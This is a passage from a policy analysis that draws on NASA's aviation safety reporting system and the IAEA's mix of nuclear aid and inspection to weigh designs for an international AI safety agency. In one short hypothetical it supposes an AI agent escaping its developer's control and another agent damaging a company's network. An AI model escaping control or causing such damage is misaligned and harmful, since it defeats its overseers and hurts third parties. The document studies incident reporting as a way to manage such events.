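NASA received 1,464 reports in the first three months, according to its first quarterly report, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The designers had expected about 2,000 reports a year, but more than 5,000 a year arrived. Eisenbraun wrote that volume rose "approximately tenfold" when NASA took over from the FAA, which would mean the FAA had been receiving roughly 150 reports a quarter. He gave no count for the FAA's year, though, and the claim came from a supporter's testimony to Congress. The rise was probably large, but its exact size is uncertain.

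NASA's arrival also coincided with other changes. Before the launch, the FAA negotiated with the main organisations of pilots, controllers and aircraft owners, and agreed to remove the names of airlines and the makes of aircraft from the database. In return, the organisations recommended the system to their members. NASA itself attributed the wide acceptance of ASRS largely to the work of these organisations' representatives. A regulator with the same endorsements might have received many more reports while still collecting them itself. But the organisations had refused to support the FAA's own scheme, and NASA's involvement was part of what they got in return for supporting the new one.

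In an older case, the recipient of the reports stayed the same but the immunity changed. From 1968 to 1971, the FAA ran a scheme for reporting near misses. It offered immunity at first but withdrew it after about a year, and reports then fell so sharply that the FAA abandoned the scheme. The model predicts both results, since ending immunity increases the loss *L*, while moving the files to NASA reduces *q*, the chance that pilots have to reckon with. But the account of the near-miss scheme also comes from testimony by people who wanted to keep immunity.

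### What the immunity covered

ASRS combined two kinds of protection. Under use immunity, the FAA may not use a report as evidence. Under transactional immunity, the reporter escapes punishment even if the FAA learns of the violation from someone else. In the model, use immunity keeps *q* low, and transactional immunity makes the fear of discovery a reason to report.

The FAA and NASA had a procedure for honouring it. If a controller saw a pilot break a rule, the FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether anyone had reported the incident. If someone had, the FAA normally dropped the case. Its investigators thus learned that a report existed, but not what was in it.

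Some reports had no such protection. NASA sent reports of crimes to the Justice Department, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with the reporter's name attached. The FAA could not use reports of recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but it could punish the pilot on evidence it found itself.

ASRS protects reports of events that nearly caused serious harm, but it does not protect reports of accidents, which is a large exclusion. Reynard explained that his staff could not put themselves above the law by withholding information about accidents. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that caught an escaped agent within the hour could report in confidence. A developer whose agent had damaged another company's network probably could not, even though engineers elsewhere would learn more from its account.

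### The dispute of 1979

In March 1979 FAA head Langhorne Bond announced that he would end the waiver while leaving reports anonymous. He said that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots but could not take another 116 because of the immunity. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond also doubted that the reports were worth much. His regional directors unanimously told him that they had learned nothing significant from ASRS.

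His opponents disputed the figures. John Burton, who chaired the responsible subcommittee in the House of Representatives, found that about 28 per cent of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA hadn't asked NASA in time. He blamed faulty FAA equipment or procedures for another 40 per cent. Airlines also found the reports useful for training. Near Las Vegas, a pilot under controllers' direction reported descending to 3,500 feet over terrain where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. It was the second such report, so NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures. But any crashes the reports had prevented couldn't be counted, unlike Bond's lost cases, and this is the imbalance that Holmström and Milgrom's theory describes.

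Bond argued that the waiver was unnecessary because NASA had proved that it could keep names secret. In the model, his plan reduces the condition to *b* > *qL* with *q* close to zero, so anyone who gained from reporting would continue to report. But pilots gain little directly, because they have to fill in a form and the benefit goes mostly to the next crew. With *b* so small, the chance to avoid a penalty might well decide whether they report. The president of the main airline pilots' union said that no pilot would provide detailed information "and then have the FAA build a case against him". The FAA would still not have seen the reports under Bond's plan, but many pilots might have shared the union president's misunderstanding.

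After a congressional hearing, the FAA agreed to a compromise that took effect in July. Only the person who filed a report would escape punishment, and only for an inadvertent violation. They had to prove they had filed within ten days, and they lost the protection if they had an earlier violation on record. The FAA could complete its investigation and record a violation, but would not impose a fine or suspend a licence. It also made its promise not to use the reports a formal regulation.

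Reynard later judged that keeping the broad waiver would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system. He thought a system might succeed without transactional immunity, but that use immunity was essential.

Pilots had an advantage that states reporting to an AI agency would lack. The FAA and NASA both answered to Congress, and when the FAA tried to change the reporting terms on its own, a committee with power over it intervened. An international agency would answer to a board of governments, some of which might want the evidence for themselves.

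### Fifty years of growth

The number of reports kept rising after the immunity became narrower. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) gives a figure of 32,000 a year, up from about 3,000 in the early days, although other sources put the early figure higher. The total for 2023 was 106,087, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. By April 2026, NASA generally received over 10,000 reports a month, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

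Trust may explain part of the growth in reports. NASA had received more than 1.4 million of them without ever revealing a reporter's identity, according to *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. But there are other possible causes. Reporters can now file online, and airlines' own reporting programmes send data to ASRS automatically. A programme for controllers also sends reports, as Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes. The narrower immunity may have added reports too, since everyone involved in an incident now had to file one to be safe. The total also depends on how much people fly. It fell 39 per cent, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, presumably because the pandemic stopped much flying and not because pilots had become more suspicious.

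Stricter enforcement is another possible cause. The FAA now detects more deviations, partly with software that analyses traffic, and may cite a pilot who had no idea that anyone had noticed. Flying's *Is the FAA After Your Ticket?* therefore advised pilots to report every incident or error promptly. Another Flying article reported that, after a change in FAA policy, the airline pilots' union was telling its members to report even the most minor deviations. The author feared that anxious pilots would overload NASA's system with trivial reports, and that the FAA was undermining the trust the system depends on.

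## Why did the IAEA combine promotion with inspection, and what did that cost?

American aviation got candid reports by no longer sending them to the agency that punished pilots. Twenty years earlier, the founders of the IAEA had deliberately put assistance and inspection in one organisation because they expected governments to admit the inspectors in order to get the help.

### From owner to broker

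The United States first proposed a much stronger arrangement. In June 1946 its delegate to a new UN commission, Bernard Baruch, called for an international authority that would own or manage all nuclear activities with military potential, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Members of the Security Council would not be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first and refused to give up its veto, so the plan failed.

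Baruch drew on a State Department report, overseen by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, that contains an early argument for combining the missions. Their advisers doubted that inspectors alone could keep up with the engineers they watched. They thought good scientists would not want to spend their careers checking other people's work, and that an organisation that did no research might fail to recognise a new route to a bomb. They therefore wanted the international authority to develop nuclear energy itself. An AI inspectorate might also struggle to attract good scientists, but it could offer them safety research without promoting AI.

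President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" proposal of December 1953 was more modest. The nuclear powers would give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an agency, which would distribute it for peaceful use. The agency would be a broker rather than an owner, and would have authority only over the material that passed through it.

### Help with conditions attached

Governments finished the IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, in October 1956. Article II gives the agency two duties. It must seek to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and it must ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its help for a military purpose. The second duty covers only the agency's own assistance, not weapons programmes in general.

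Article III lists the tasks that follow from these duties, including supplying materials, training scientists, setting safety standards and applying safeguards. The agency may apply safeguards to anything it supplies, but to anything else only at the request of a state or the parties to a nuclear deal. The same article bars the agency from making its aid subject to political, economic or military conditions that are incompatible with the Statute.

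Suppose a government in 1960 wanted a research reactor and the enriched uranium to run it from the IAEA. Under Article XI, it would send its plans to the Board of Governors, which would consider whether the project was useful, feasible and safe. If the Board approved, the government would sign an agreement to accept safeguards and not use the help for military purposes. Under Article XII, the agency could then examine the reactor's design, demand operating records and send inspectors with access "at all times to all places and data" they needed to account for the material. The same inspectors would check whether the operators followed the agency's health and safety rules.

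If inspectors discovered a violation, they would report it to the director general, who had to pass the report to the Board. The Board would tell the government to correct the violation and would inform all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. If the government still did nothing, the Board could cut off the aid and demand the equipment and material back.

This penalty could hurt only a government that had accepted help, and few governments got their reactors through the IAEA. The United States and other suppliers mostly preferred to deal with customers directly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, closed much of this gap by requiring members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, whoever supplied it. In return, the treaty affirms every member's right to share in peaceful nuclear technology.

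The bargain now applied to the treaty as a whole, and an individual country could receive aid without comprehensive inspection. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), a review by the US Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that 17 states and territories with no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force received about $6.7 million in IAEA aid in 2007. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, received $24.6 million between 1997 and 2007. They were entitled to this aid as members of the agency.

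### One board, two sources of money

The Board appoints a single director general to head the agency's staff for four-year terms, subject to approval by the annual conference of all members. One department handles safeguards and another handles technical cooperation, which provides equipment, training and expert help. But the same 35-member Board approves aid projects and rules on violations, and the safeguards department reviews aid projects for weapons risks. The Statute forbids staff to disclose confidential information, but it contains no firewall between departments. The agency has one chain of command and specialised staff, so it falls somewhere between the first two designs for AI.

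The table groups the main lines of the 2026 budget by mission, using figures from *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025). It leaves out €94.6 million for management and administration.

| Mission | Budget line | 2026, € million |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Nuclear verification | 171.4 |
| Safety | Nuclear safety and security | 42.8 |
| Promotion | Nuclear power and science, techniques for development, and management of technical cooperation | 127.3 |
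| Promotion | Technical cooperation projects, outside the regular budget | 129.1 |

These categories are approximate. Some technical cooperation projects improve safety, and the IAEA uses "nuclear security" to mean protecting material and plants from thieves and saboteurs. Still, the agency spends more on promotion than on the inspections the public knows it for, and it spends the least on safety.

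Inspections and aid are also funded differently. Members pay for inspections through compulsory dues, which the IAEA calculates separately from dues for the rest of the regular budget so that some states pay less than the full rate. Most of the money for aid projects comes from a fund that members are expected, but not required, to pay into. In 2007, according to GAO, 62 members paid less than their expected share, and 47 of them paid nothing.

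Governments have tied promotion and inspection together politically. Hibbs (2017) recounts in *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?* that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the agency far more inspecting to do, and countries with advanced nuclear technology wanted to pay for it. Countries without it agreed to let the safeguards budget grow if the cooperation fund grew too. Some participants considered this a cynical compromise. Between 1970 and 1994, annual spending on safeguards rose from $1.2 million to about $100 million, while the fund rose from about $5 million to about $50 million.

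Poorer countries thus gained some influence over the budget for inspecting them, and richer ones had to pay for promotion as well to get inspections. As those figures show, spending on the two was never in a fixed ratio, and the link may also have loosened. Hibbs reported €135 million for safeguards and €90 million for the fund in 2017. The 2026 budget has about a quarter more for verification, but the €92.1 million expected for core cooperation projects is only slightly more than the 2017 figure for the fund. The two sets of figures may not be exactly comparable.

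Donors' reluctance to pay now limits the IAEA more than the old bargain does. Members held the 2026 regular budget at its 2025 level, with no allowance for inflation. The EU warned in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) that repeated budgets of this kind amount to real cuts. It added that the agency is legally obliged to carry out safeguards, which will likely need more money as the amount of nuclear material under inspection grows. The agency has no such obligation to fund most of its safety and aid work, so that work may be easier to cut. This is a form of the drift toward one mission that Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts, but it has a legal cause, and a separate safety agency with no treaty obligations could be just as vulnerable to cuts.

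### Did the aid help weapons programmes?

The most direct criticism of combining promotion with inspection is that the IAEA helped some states toward the nuclear weapons it was supposed to prevent. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) tested this statistically by comparing states' records of IAEA aid with their decisions since 1972 to seek nuclear weapons. Earlier research had examined nuclear assistance from one country to another but overlooked the IAEA's programme, the most widely available source. The study focused on aid related to the fuel cycle, which runs from uranium mining through enrichment to the handling of spent fuel, because a weapons programme needs many of the same skills. States that received this aid were significantly more likely to pursue weapons.

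This doesn't prove that the aid led states to pursue weapons. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to request fuel-cycle projects, and it would do so before its weapons programme became visible. Few states have started such a programme, so a handful of cases can strongly affect the result. Pursuing a weapon is also very different from having one.

If ambition explains the requests, inspectors may be able to use them as a warning. An agency that both promotes nuclear technology and inspects its use can notice when a country with no power reactors becomes interested in reprocessing spent fuel. But once governments realise that inspectors read their applications, those with something to hide will apply elsewhere, and some innocent ones may too.

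Other scholars doubt that civil nuclear help does much for weapons programmes. Hymans (2011) argued that it may often "subtly but seriously" hamper a developing country's capacity to build weapons, for example if scientists who train abroad never come home. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* instead attributes the good record of civil programmes to obstacles created by officials, who have worried since the beginning of the nuclear age that energy programmes would lead to bombs. Many of those obstacles have worked. On this account, policing has kept civil nuclear energy fairly safe, which supports having both help and inspection, but not necessarily in one agency.

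GAO found that American officials and national laboratories reviewed 1,565 proposed IAEA aid projects between 1998 and 2006, but for 97 per cent of them the IAEA had supplied only a title. The reviewers identified some potential weapons risk in 43 proposals, and the IAEA approved 34 of these. The State Department had a record of how it had responded to the reviewers' concerns in only one case. The IAEA also gave about 1,600 people a year fellowships to study nuclear subjects abroad, and did not systematically check whether they later worked on peaceful programmes.

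These findings are less alarming than they sound, because the 43 proposals made up under 3 per cent of the total and were identified as potential risks, not as diversions. GAO noted in a follow-up that the vast majority of projects had not involved sensitive material or technology. The State Department said that no project in the countries it listed as sponsors of terrorism had been shown to contribute to a weapons of mass destruction programme, but the auditors replied that there was too little information to be certain.

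The GAO auditors also reviewed only what the US government knew. The IAEA's own inspectors may have known far more about the projects, which is one supposed advantage of combining promotion and inspection in one agency. GAO asked about the IAEA's internal reviews of the projects, but the IAEA restricted access to those reviews, so the auditors could not judge whether they worked. This secrecy protects the inspectors' methods and the recipients' plans, but it also leaves donors unable to tell whether combining the two functions helps.

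### A power-plant study for Syria

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that the United States later described as an undeclared nuclear reactor. IAEA inspectors visited the site in June 2008 and were still investigating in November, when the Board had to approve the next three years of technical cooperation. The programme included a $350,000 study of whether, and where, Syria could build a nuclear power station. Ynetnews' *IAEA governors at odds over Syria bid for atom aid* reported that nobody objected to Syria's seven other projects, which were for medicine or farming.

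*IAEA/TACC Wrap-Up* (2008), a cable from the US mission in Vienna, gives the fullest account of the dispute, though the United States was a party to it. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and a few others argued that the agency should not help a country plan a reactor while agency inspectors suspected that country of hiding one. Developing countries, led by Cuba and Brazil, accused them of politicising aid, and several invoked an inalienable right to peaceful nuclear technology. Egypt asked why Israel received assistance. The EU could not agree on a position because Spain wanted to adopt the programme unchanged.

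The director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, then spoke in favour of the project. According to Dawn's *Anti-Syria move can discredit IAEA*, he said that the study had no military use and that withholding aid because of unproven allegations was "not part of our lexicon". Arms Control Wonk's *Can the IAEA Suspend Assistance to Syria?* (2008) quotes a news report in which he also recalled that claims about Iraqi weapons had turned out to be "bonkers" after a terrible war.

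His legal case was good but incomplete. Article XII lets the Board suspend aid only after it has found a violation and given the state time to correct it, and the Board had not yet made any finding against Syria. But the study was a new project, and Article XI lets the Board consider any relevant matter before approving one, so postponing it would not clearly have been a suspension. Even an official finding had not quickly ended aid to Iran. According to GAO, the agency restricted projects there about 17 months after the finding, once the Security Council had acted.

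The objectors could have blocked agreement on the whole programme, worth $253 million according to the IAEA's *November Board Concluded in Vienna*, but did not think they could win a vote. After three days they settled for assurances that the staff would monitor the study closely and make sure Syria used any equipment only as intended, and that governments could reopen the question "in the light of further developments". In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor, and the Board referred Syria to the Security Council. The matter remained open for many years. In a 2025 speech reprinted by Energy Jobline (2025), the agency's head said that Syria's new president had agreed to cooperate with full transparency.

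A paper study probably did little to advance anyone's weapons programme. The greater harm was to the director general's position. He had to defend the fairness of the aid programme while his inspectors were building a case against one of its recipients, and both sides could take his remarks as a comment on the case. His supporters would say he was also protecting the inspectors' credibility, because an agency that punishes people before it has finished investigating will get less access. The US mission suspected that Japan had kept quiet because its ambassador wanted to be the next director general. If so, putting promotion and inspection under one post had also given a government a reason not to speak about either.

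Splitting the agency might not have prevented the quarrel. The same governments, with the same suspicions, would have sat on the board of a separate aid organisation. But its head could have defended the study on technical grounds without seeming to judge whether Syria was guilty.

### Does aid keep states in the system?

The State Department criticised the Syrian project but opposed cutting aid to states it considered dangerous. It told GAO that paying the full American share helped maintain international support for the agency, including for safeguards. The IAEA official in charge of technical cooperation also wanted to engage as many countries as possible, and said that "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries" in the programme. Hibbs described aid as the main reason the great majority of members belong. An agency that only carried out inspections would have little to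 offer a country that has no reactors but needs help treating cancer.

Membership figures fit this explanation. Twenty countries joined in the decade before the 2026 budget, bringing the total to 180, although some may have joined for advice on nuclear power rather than for projects. But the Stimson Center's *The Role of the IAEA in Balancing Security and Development Priorities* reports that some governments in the Global South have kept their distance. It attributes this to the agency's image as a "nuclear watchdog", which keeps them from seeing how it would be useful to them.

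A 1979 rule provides one small test of whether controls put recipients off. The Board required every recipient of aid to sign an agreement that its projects would be peaceful. According to Hibbs, a few states gave up future aid on principle. Most accepted the condition. This suggests that attaching a modest control to something valuable drives away few participants. However, promising to use a cancer-treatment machine peacefully is much easier than telling an inspectorate about an accident.

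It is harder to show that aid makes states easier to inspect. North Korea left the IAEA in June 1994, days after the Board suspended most aid to the country to punish it for obstructing inspectors. The dispute over inspections was reason enough to leave, so the loss of aid may have made no difference. North Korea nevertheless remained bound by its safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty and a separate deal with Washington kept some inspectors there until 2002.

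Since the 1990s the agency has asked states to sign an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. Signing is voluntary, so aid might have more influence here, but the agency was not using it to obtain signatures. GAO found that 62 states and territories without a protocol in force received about $43.2 million in aid in 2007. The aid seems to have earned general goodwill more than any particular access.

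An AI agency would start in a weaker position than the IAEA has now, because no treaty obliges states to accept inspections of their AI programmes. As in 1956, controls would depend on how much states valued the benefits offered in return. Reactor technology was scarce then, and a few suppliers could attach conditions to it. Open-weight AI models are free to download, but computing power is not, so access to computing power might be the closest equivalent to enriched uranium.

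Combining the missions may also have slowed the inspectors. Roberts observed in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that conflicting goals within the agency sometimes delay the adoption of new safeguards tools, and that it is unclear which goal takes priority. But governments that resist intrusive inspections would also resist them in a separate inspectorate.

### Why countries split their own agencies

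The IAEA kept promotion and inspection together, but several of its member states decided that the agency promoting nuclear power should not also regulate it. The US Atomic Energy Commission both developed nuclear power and licensed reactors. Critics accused it of neglecting safety because strict rules would slow the industry it was trying to build. In 1974 Congress abolished it, giving licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

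Japan made a similar change after the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011. Its nuclear safety agency had belonged to the industry ministry, which promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the company that ran the plant. A new regulator, attached to the environment ministry, opened in September 2012. By then, an international safety convention for which the IAEA acts as secretariat required its members to separate regulation from promotion.

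These splits separated promotion from safety regulation, so they are weak evidence on whether safety and security belong together. They also addressed decisions the IAEA rarely makes, such as whether a reactor may open. A national regulator can keep a reactor closed, which costs its owner money every day, and a ministry that wants more nuclear power has a reason to let it open. The IAEA doesn't license power stations. It can encourage a country to build one, but the country's own regulator has to approve it. There is some evidence that the IAEA's encouragement is cautious. Hibbs met an East African official who arrived at an IAEA seminar planning a plant within ten years and left thinking that his country would need thirty.

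Part of the problem remains even when the agency doesn't issue licences. An agency that has spent years helping a country's nuclear programme may be slow to conclude that the programme is hiding something, because the finding would embarrass its own staff. The founders seem to have foreseen a version of this, since Article XII also requires the inspectors to check that the agency's own operations are safe and aren't used for military purposes. But the inspectors report to the same director general as the rest of the staff.

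How far the lesson from national regulators applies to AI therefore depends on the agency's powers. If the agency could block the release of a model, as OpenAI's founders proposed in 2023, it would in effect issue licences. If it also ran a fund like the one planned at Bridgetown, and had paid to install that model in forty health ministries, its staff would have the same reason to overlook a failed safety test as the Atomic Energy Commission had to overlook a faulty reactor.

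## Have the IAEA's inspections harmed its safety work?

An agency that promotes a technology may be too lenient with the countries it helps. Inspections could instead make those countries wary of the agency's safety experts. The IAEA's director general has overseen both inspectors and safety experts for decades, so if inspections discourage countries from cooperating on safety, the agency's record should show it.

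### Binding inspections and voluntary safety reviews

The IAEA's safeguards inspections have much more legal force than its safety work. Inspections are compulsory for most countries, and the Board of Governors must report any violation it finds to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The Board has some freedom over when it reports. It found Iran in breach in June 2025 but put off the report three times before voting for it in September 2026, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council*.

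Inspectors also have duties toward the states they inspect. The model safeguards agreement, which Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) quotes, requires the agency to avoid hampering a country's economic development and to protect its industrial secrets. With some exceptions, such as reports to the Board, the agency may not pass on what it learns to any state, organisation or person. This rule protects a country from leaks to its rivals, but it doesn't stop inspectors from sharing information with the agency's safety staff.

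By contrast, each government is responsible for the safety of its own plants. National regulators decide whether to enforce the IAEA's advisory standards, and the agency reviews a power plant or a regulator only when the government invites it.

The main treaty in this field is the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994, which grew out of the Chernobyl accident of 1986. The accident spread fallout across Europe and helped convince governments that one country's reactor was a danger to its neighbours (Washington, *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime*, 1997). The Convention took effect in October 1996 and had 77 parties by 2015 (IAEA, *Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety to Start Diplomatic Conference*, 2015). About every three years, each party writes a report on the safety of its plants, the others send it questions, and they discuss the answers in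 Vienna. Parties can ask each other embarrassing questions, but they cannot inspect each other's reactors or punish a party for a bad report.

### The attempt to toughen the rules after Fukushima

In June 2011, three months after the accident at Fukushima, the agency's then director general, Yukiya Amano, asked ministers to accept much more scrutiny. In a speech published by the IAEA, he proposed that governments consent in advance to reviews of all their nuclear plants. The agency would then choose about one in ten at random to review over, say, three years. He reasoned that operators would take more care if any plant might be chosen. According to IAEA conference summaries, some participants wanted to make the reviews mandatory and publish the results.

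The agency weakened the proposal over the summer, dropping the one-in-ten target and the random selection. Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) reported that one draft of the agency's action plan still had countries "commit to periodically invite peer reviews", but the next only "strongly encouraged" them to host reviews voluntarily. The Board adopted the plan by consensus in September, after Canada had called it a timid response. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Agency’s Board Adopts Safety Plan* (2011) quotes a diplomat who named Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Argentina as the main opponents of giving the agency more authority over safety. The United States was also comfortable with the weaker text, and Energy Daily's *Post Fukushima UN action plan approved* reported that American pressure had done the most to weaken Amano's ideas.

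Switzerland tried again in December 2013, proposing an amendment to the Convention that would have required new plants to be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid long-term off-site contamination. Countries would also have had to apply these aims to existing plants when deciding on improvements. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting agreed to hold a conference on the proposal, but the parties then decided to proceed by consensus, so a few opponents could block it. The conference in February 2015 adopted the Vienna Declaration instead, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015). Its principles are similar but not legally binding, and they cover improvements to old plants only where these are "reasonably practicable or achievable".

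Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI, called the result a success for Switzerland and for nuclear safety worldwide in ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. But Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* quotes him as saying that the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide had not been achieved.

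### Were governments afraid of inspectors?

None of the objections that diplomats reported concerned weapons inspectors. In 2011 the French ecology minister said some countries were wary "for reasons of sovereignty", according to CHEManager's *UN Atom Chief Yukiya Amano Urges Nuclear Safety Inspections, Tests*. The United States believed that national regulators should have full control of safety. In 2015, according to *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015), opponents argued that parliaments would take too long to ratify an amendment to the safety treaty, and Wanner thought many countries also feared the cost of refitting old reactors. Some diplomats added that a more punishing treaty might put off countries that already disliked peer review. This last objection resembles the argument against a combined agency, but the feared penalties would have come from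 the safety treaty itself.

Governments don't always give their real reasons, so it also matters which ones objected. Five of the six countries that opposed or resisted the stronger plan in 2011 have nuclear weapons, and safeguards cover only part of their nuclear activities. Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and New Zealand wanted more scrutiny, and all of them accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. If inspections made governments afraid of safety reviews, the countries with full safeguards should have objected more than the nuclear-armed ones.

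But countries with nuclear weapons also have more to hide from any visitor. India hosted its first IAEA safety review of a power plant in 2012, at two reactors that safeguards inspectors were already visiting. India may have found it easier to show reviewers a plant with no military secrets. Any plant that did have such secrets would be just as sensitive to open to reviewers from a separate safety agency.

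Japan's behaviour after the 2011 Fukushima accident also suggests that states can be reluctant to involve the IAEA even when they don't fear its inspectors' suspicion. Nobody seriously suspected Japan of diverting nuclear material, yet it was unwilling to involve the agency in the first days after the accident, according to Findlay's *Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog*. The IAEA chose to release only information that the Japanese authorities had provided or checked, which gave the impression that it was deferring to a member. Neighbouring countries criticised Japan's response, and Amano, the agency's director general, called for more transparency. Japan then became remarkably open and asked the agency to validate almost everything it did.

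Fukushima also showed a drawback of having separate organisations. The test-ban organisation's monitoring network was tracking radioactive particles from the damaged plant from the start, but it had no standing arrangement to pass the data to the IAEA, which was in the same building. A joint group had proposed closer cooperation in 1998. Findlay recounts that China, India, the United States and others blocked the proposal on the IAEA's Board, partly because the two organisations had different members and partly because the test-ban treaty was not yet in force. Amano had to ask for the data on 16 March, five days after the accident, and they began to arrive two days later. The test-ban organisation didn't join the meetings that coordinated the international response until 11 April.

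### Safety help for the Arak reactor

Iran is a better test of the argument, because the agency's safety work and its suspicions concerned the same country and sometimes the same building. In 2006 Iran asked the IAEA for help with the safety of a research reactor it was building at Arak. According to Iran Watch's *Iran Requests Safety Aid for the Arak Nuclear Reactor from the IAEA* (2006), Iranian officials said that the reactor would produce isotopes for hospitals and that the agency had a duty to help. But it was a heavy-water reactor of a design well suited to making plutonium. Boureston and Lacey's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation* put its expected output at about nine kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for one or two bombs. The IAEA's Board had already asked Iran several times to reconsider building it.

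The Board usually approved requests for aid without much debate. IRNA's *IAEA board to make decision on Arak heavy water reactor* (2006) reported that this time Western governments objected, while Russia, China and many developing countries supported helping the reactor meet the agency's safety standards. According to an American cable published by Scoop, Iran's delegation warned that Iran would build the reactor anyway and that a refusal could lead to a law limiting cooperation with the IAEA.

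In November the Board approved the aid programme except for the Arak reactor. Seven other Iranian projects went ahead, according to Dawn's *IAEA blocks aid for Iran’s reactor* (2006). The compromise let both sides claim victory. The US ambassador said the project had been "removed entirely" (*Statement by U.S. Ambassador Gregory Schulte on Removing Arak*, 2006), while Iran's representative said it had not been deleted (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board denies Iranian request for help in building reactor*).

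This is the clearest case of the security mission overriding the safety mission. The Board withheld safety advice from Iran's Arak reactor because of what it might produce. Nobody was hurt, because the reactor never operated. Iran removed the core under the 2015 nuclear deal, and Israel bombed the site in 2025.

But separating the missions might not have changed the decision. Advice on making a reactor safe also helps its owner finish and start it, so governments that wanted Arak stopped would have opposed the project in a separate safety agency too. Such an agency could have ignored their objections only if its rules barred it from considering weapons risks, and those governments might then have refused to join or pay. An AI safety agency would face the same problem if a country asked for help containing a model that a treaty forbade the country to train.

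### The safety exemption of 2007

A month after the Arak decision, the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran that restricted the IAEA's technical cooperation there to food, agriculture, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes, and to certain projects for light-water reactors, the type at Iran's Bushehr power plant. The agency's staff reviewed all 55 projects that Iran was taking part in or could join. The table shows their decisions, as reported in the IAEA's *Cooperation between the Islamic Republic of Iran and the Agency* (2007).

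| Decision | National projects | Regional projects | Interregional projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 11 | 20 | 2 | Safe operation of Bushehr, training for Iran's regulator, cancer treatment |
| Allow only activities that pass a case-by-case check | 1 | 10 | 1 | General nuclear training, repair of instruments |
| Stop | 3 | 4 | 3 | Planning of future power plants, a nuclear technology centre |

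Most of the safety work continued. The staff defined safety broadly, as anything that might directly protect people and the environment from radiation. Six of the 11 national projects that continued were for safety, including a safety evaluation of a research reactor in Tehran and two projects to strengthen Iran's regulator.

Iran did lose some help. It could take part in two regional projects on power-plant safety only if they left out heavy-water plants. It also lost its place in a forum where developing countries shared their experience of running and maintaining reactors. The agency classed the forum as promotion of future nuclear power, but Bushehr's engineers might have learned something about safety there. Boureston and Lacey counted 40 per cent of the projects as partially or totally withdrawn, but only ten of these stopped completely, and the other 12 could continue in part.

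In this case, combining the missions under one director did not force the agency to choose between them. The Council had written the exemption, and the staff applied it project by project and reported their reasons to the Board. Developing countries still complained that the West was using aid as a political tool, but Iran kept cooperating on safety. In early 2010, while sanctions were in force, Iran invited an IAEA team to review its regulator before Bushehr started up. The head of Ukraine's regulator led the team.

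Iran stayed outside the Convention on Nuclear Safety for years after its Bushehr nuclear power plant began operating. Fear of inspections is a weak explanation, because the Convention doesn't require any and the Non-Proliferation Treaty already obliged Iran to accept them.

### The attacks of June 2025

The dispute became far more serious in 2025. On 12 June the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined the bombing. Iran accused the agency of fuelling the attacks with "false reports", according to Voice of Vienna's *IAEA Inspectors Oversee Refueling at Iran’s Bushehr Nuclear Plant*.

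The timing doesn't prove that the finding led to the attacks, though it made the accusation easy to believe. Israel and the United States had their own intelligence, and the agency's current head, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Still, another government could reasonably conclude that an IAEA report might one day be used to justify a war. The evidence behind the finding came from years of safeguards work, and nobody seems to have accused the safety staff of supplying any of it.

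In late June Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran cited the agency's failure to condemn the attacks and concern for the safety of its sites, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Inspections would need approval from Iran's Supreme National Security Council. By late August inspectors were back at the Bushehr reactor to watch operators refuel it. Iran's electricity supply depended on the refuelling.

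That selective cooperation continued through a second war, which began in February 2026. 72news.ru's *Иран допустил все инспекции МАГАТЭ на АЭС «Бушер» в 2026 году* (2026) reported that Iran, in a joint statement with Russia and China, said it had authorised every inspection planned at Bushehr that year. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* confirmed that inspectors had visited Bushehr in September but had no access to Iran's other facilities. The inspectors therefore can't account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which could be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

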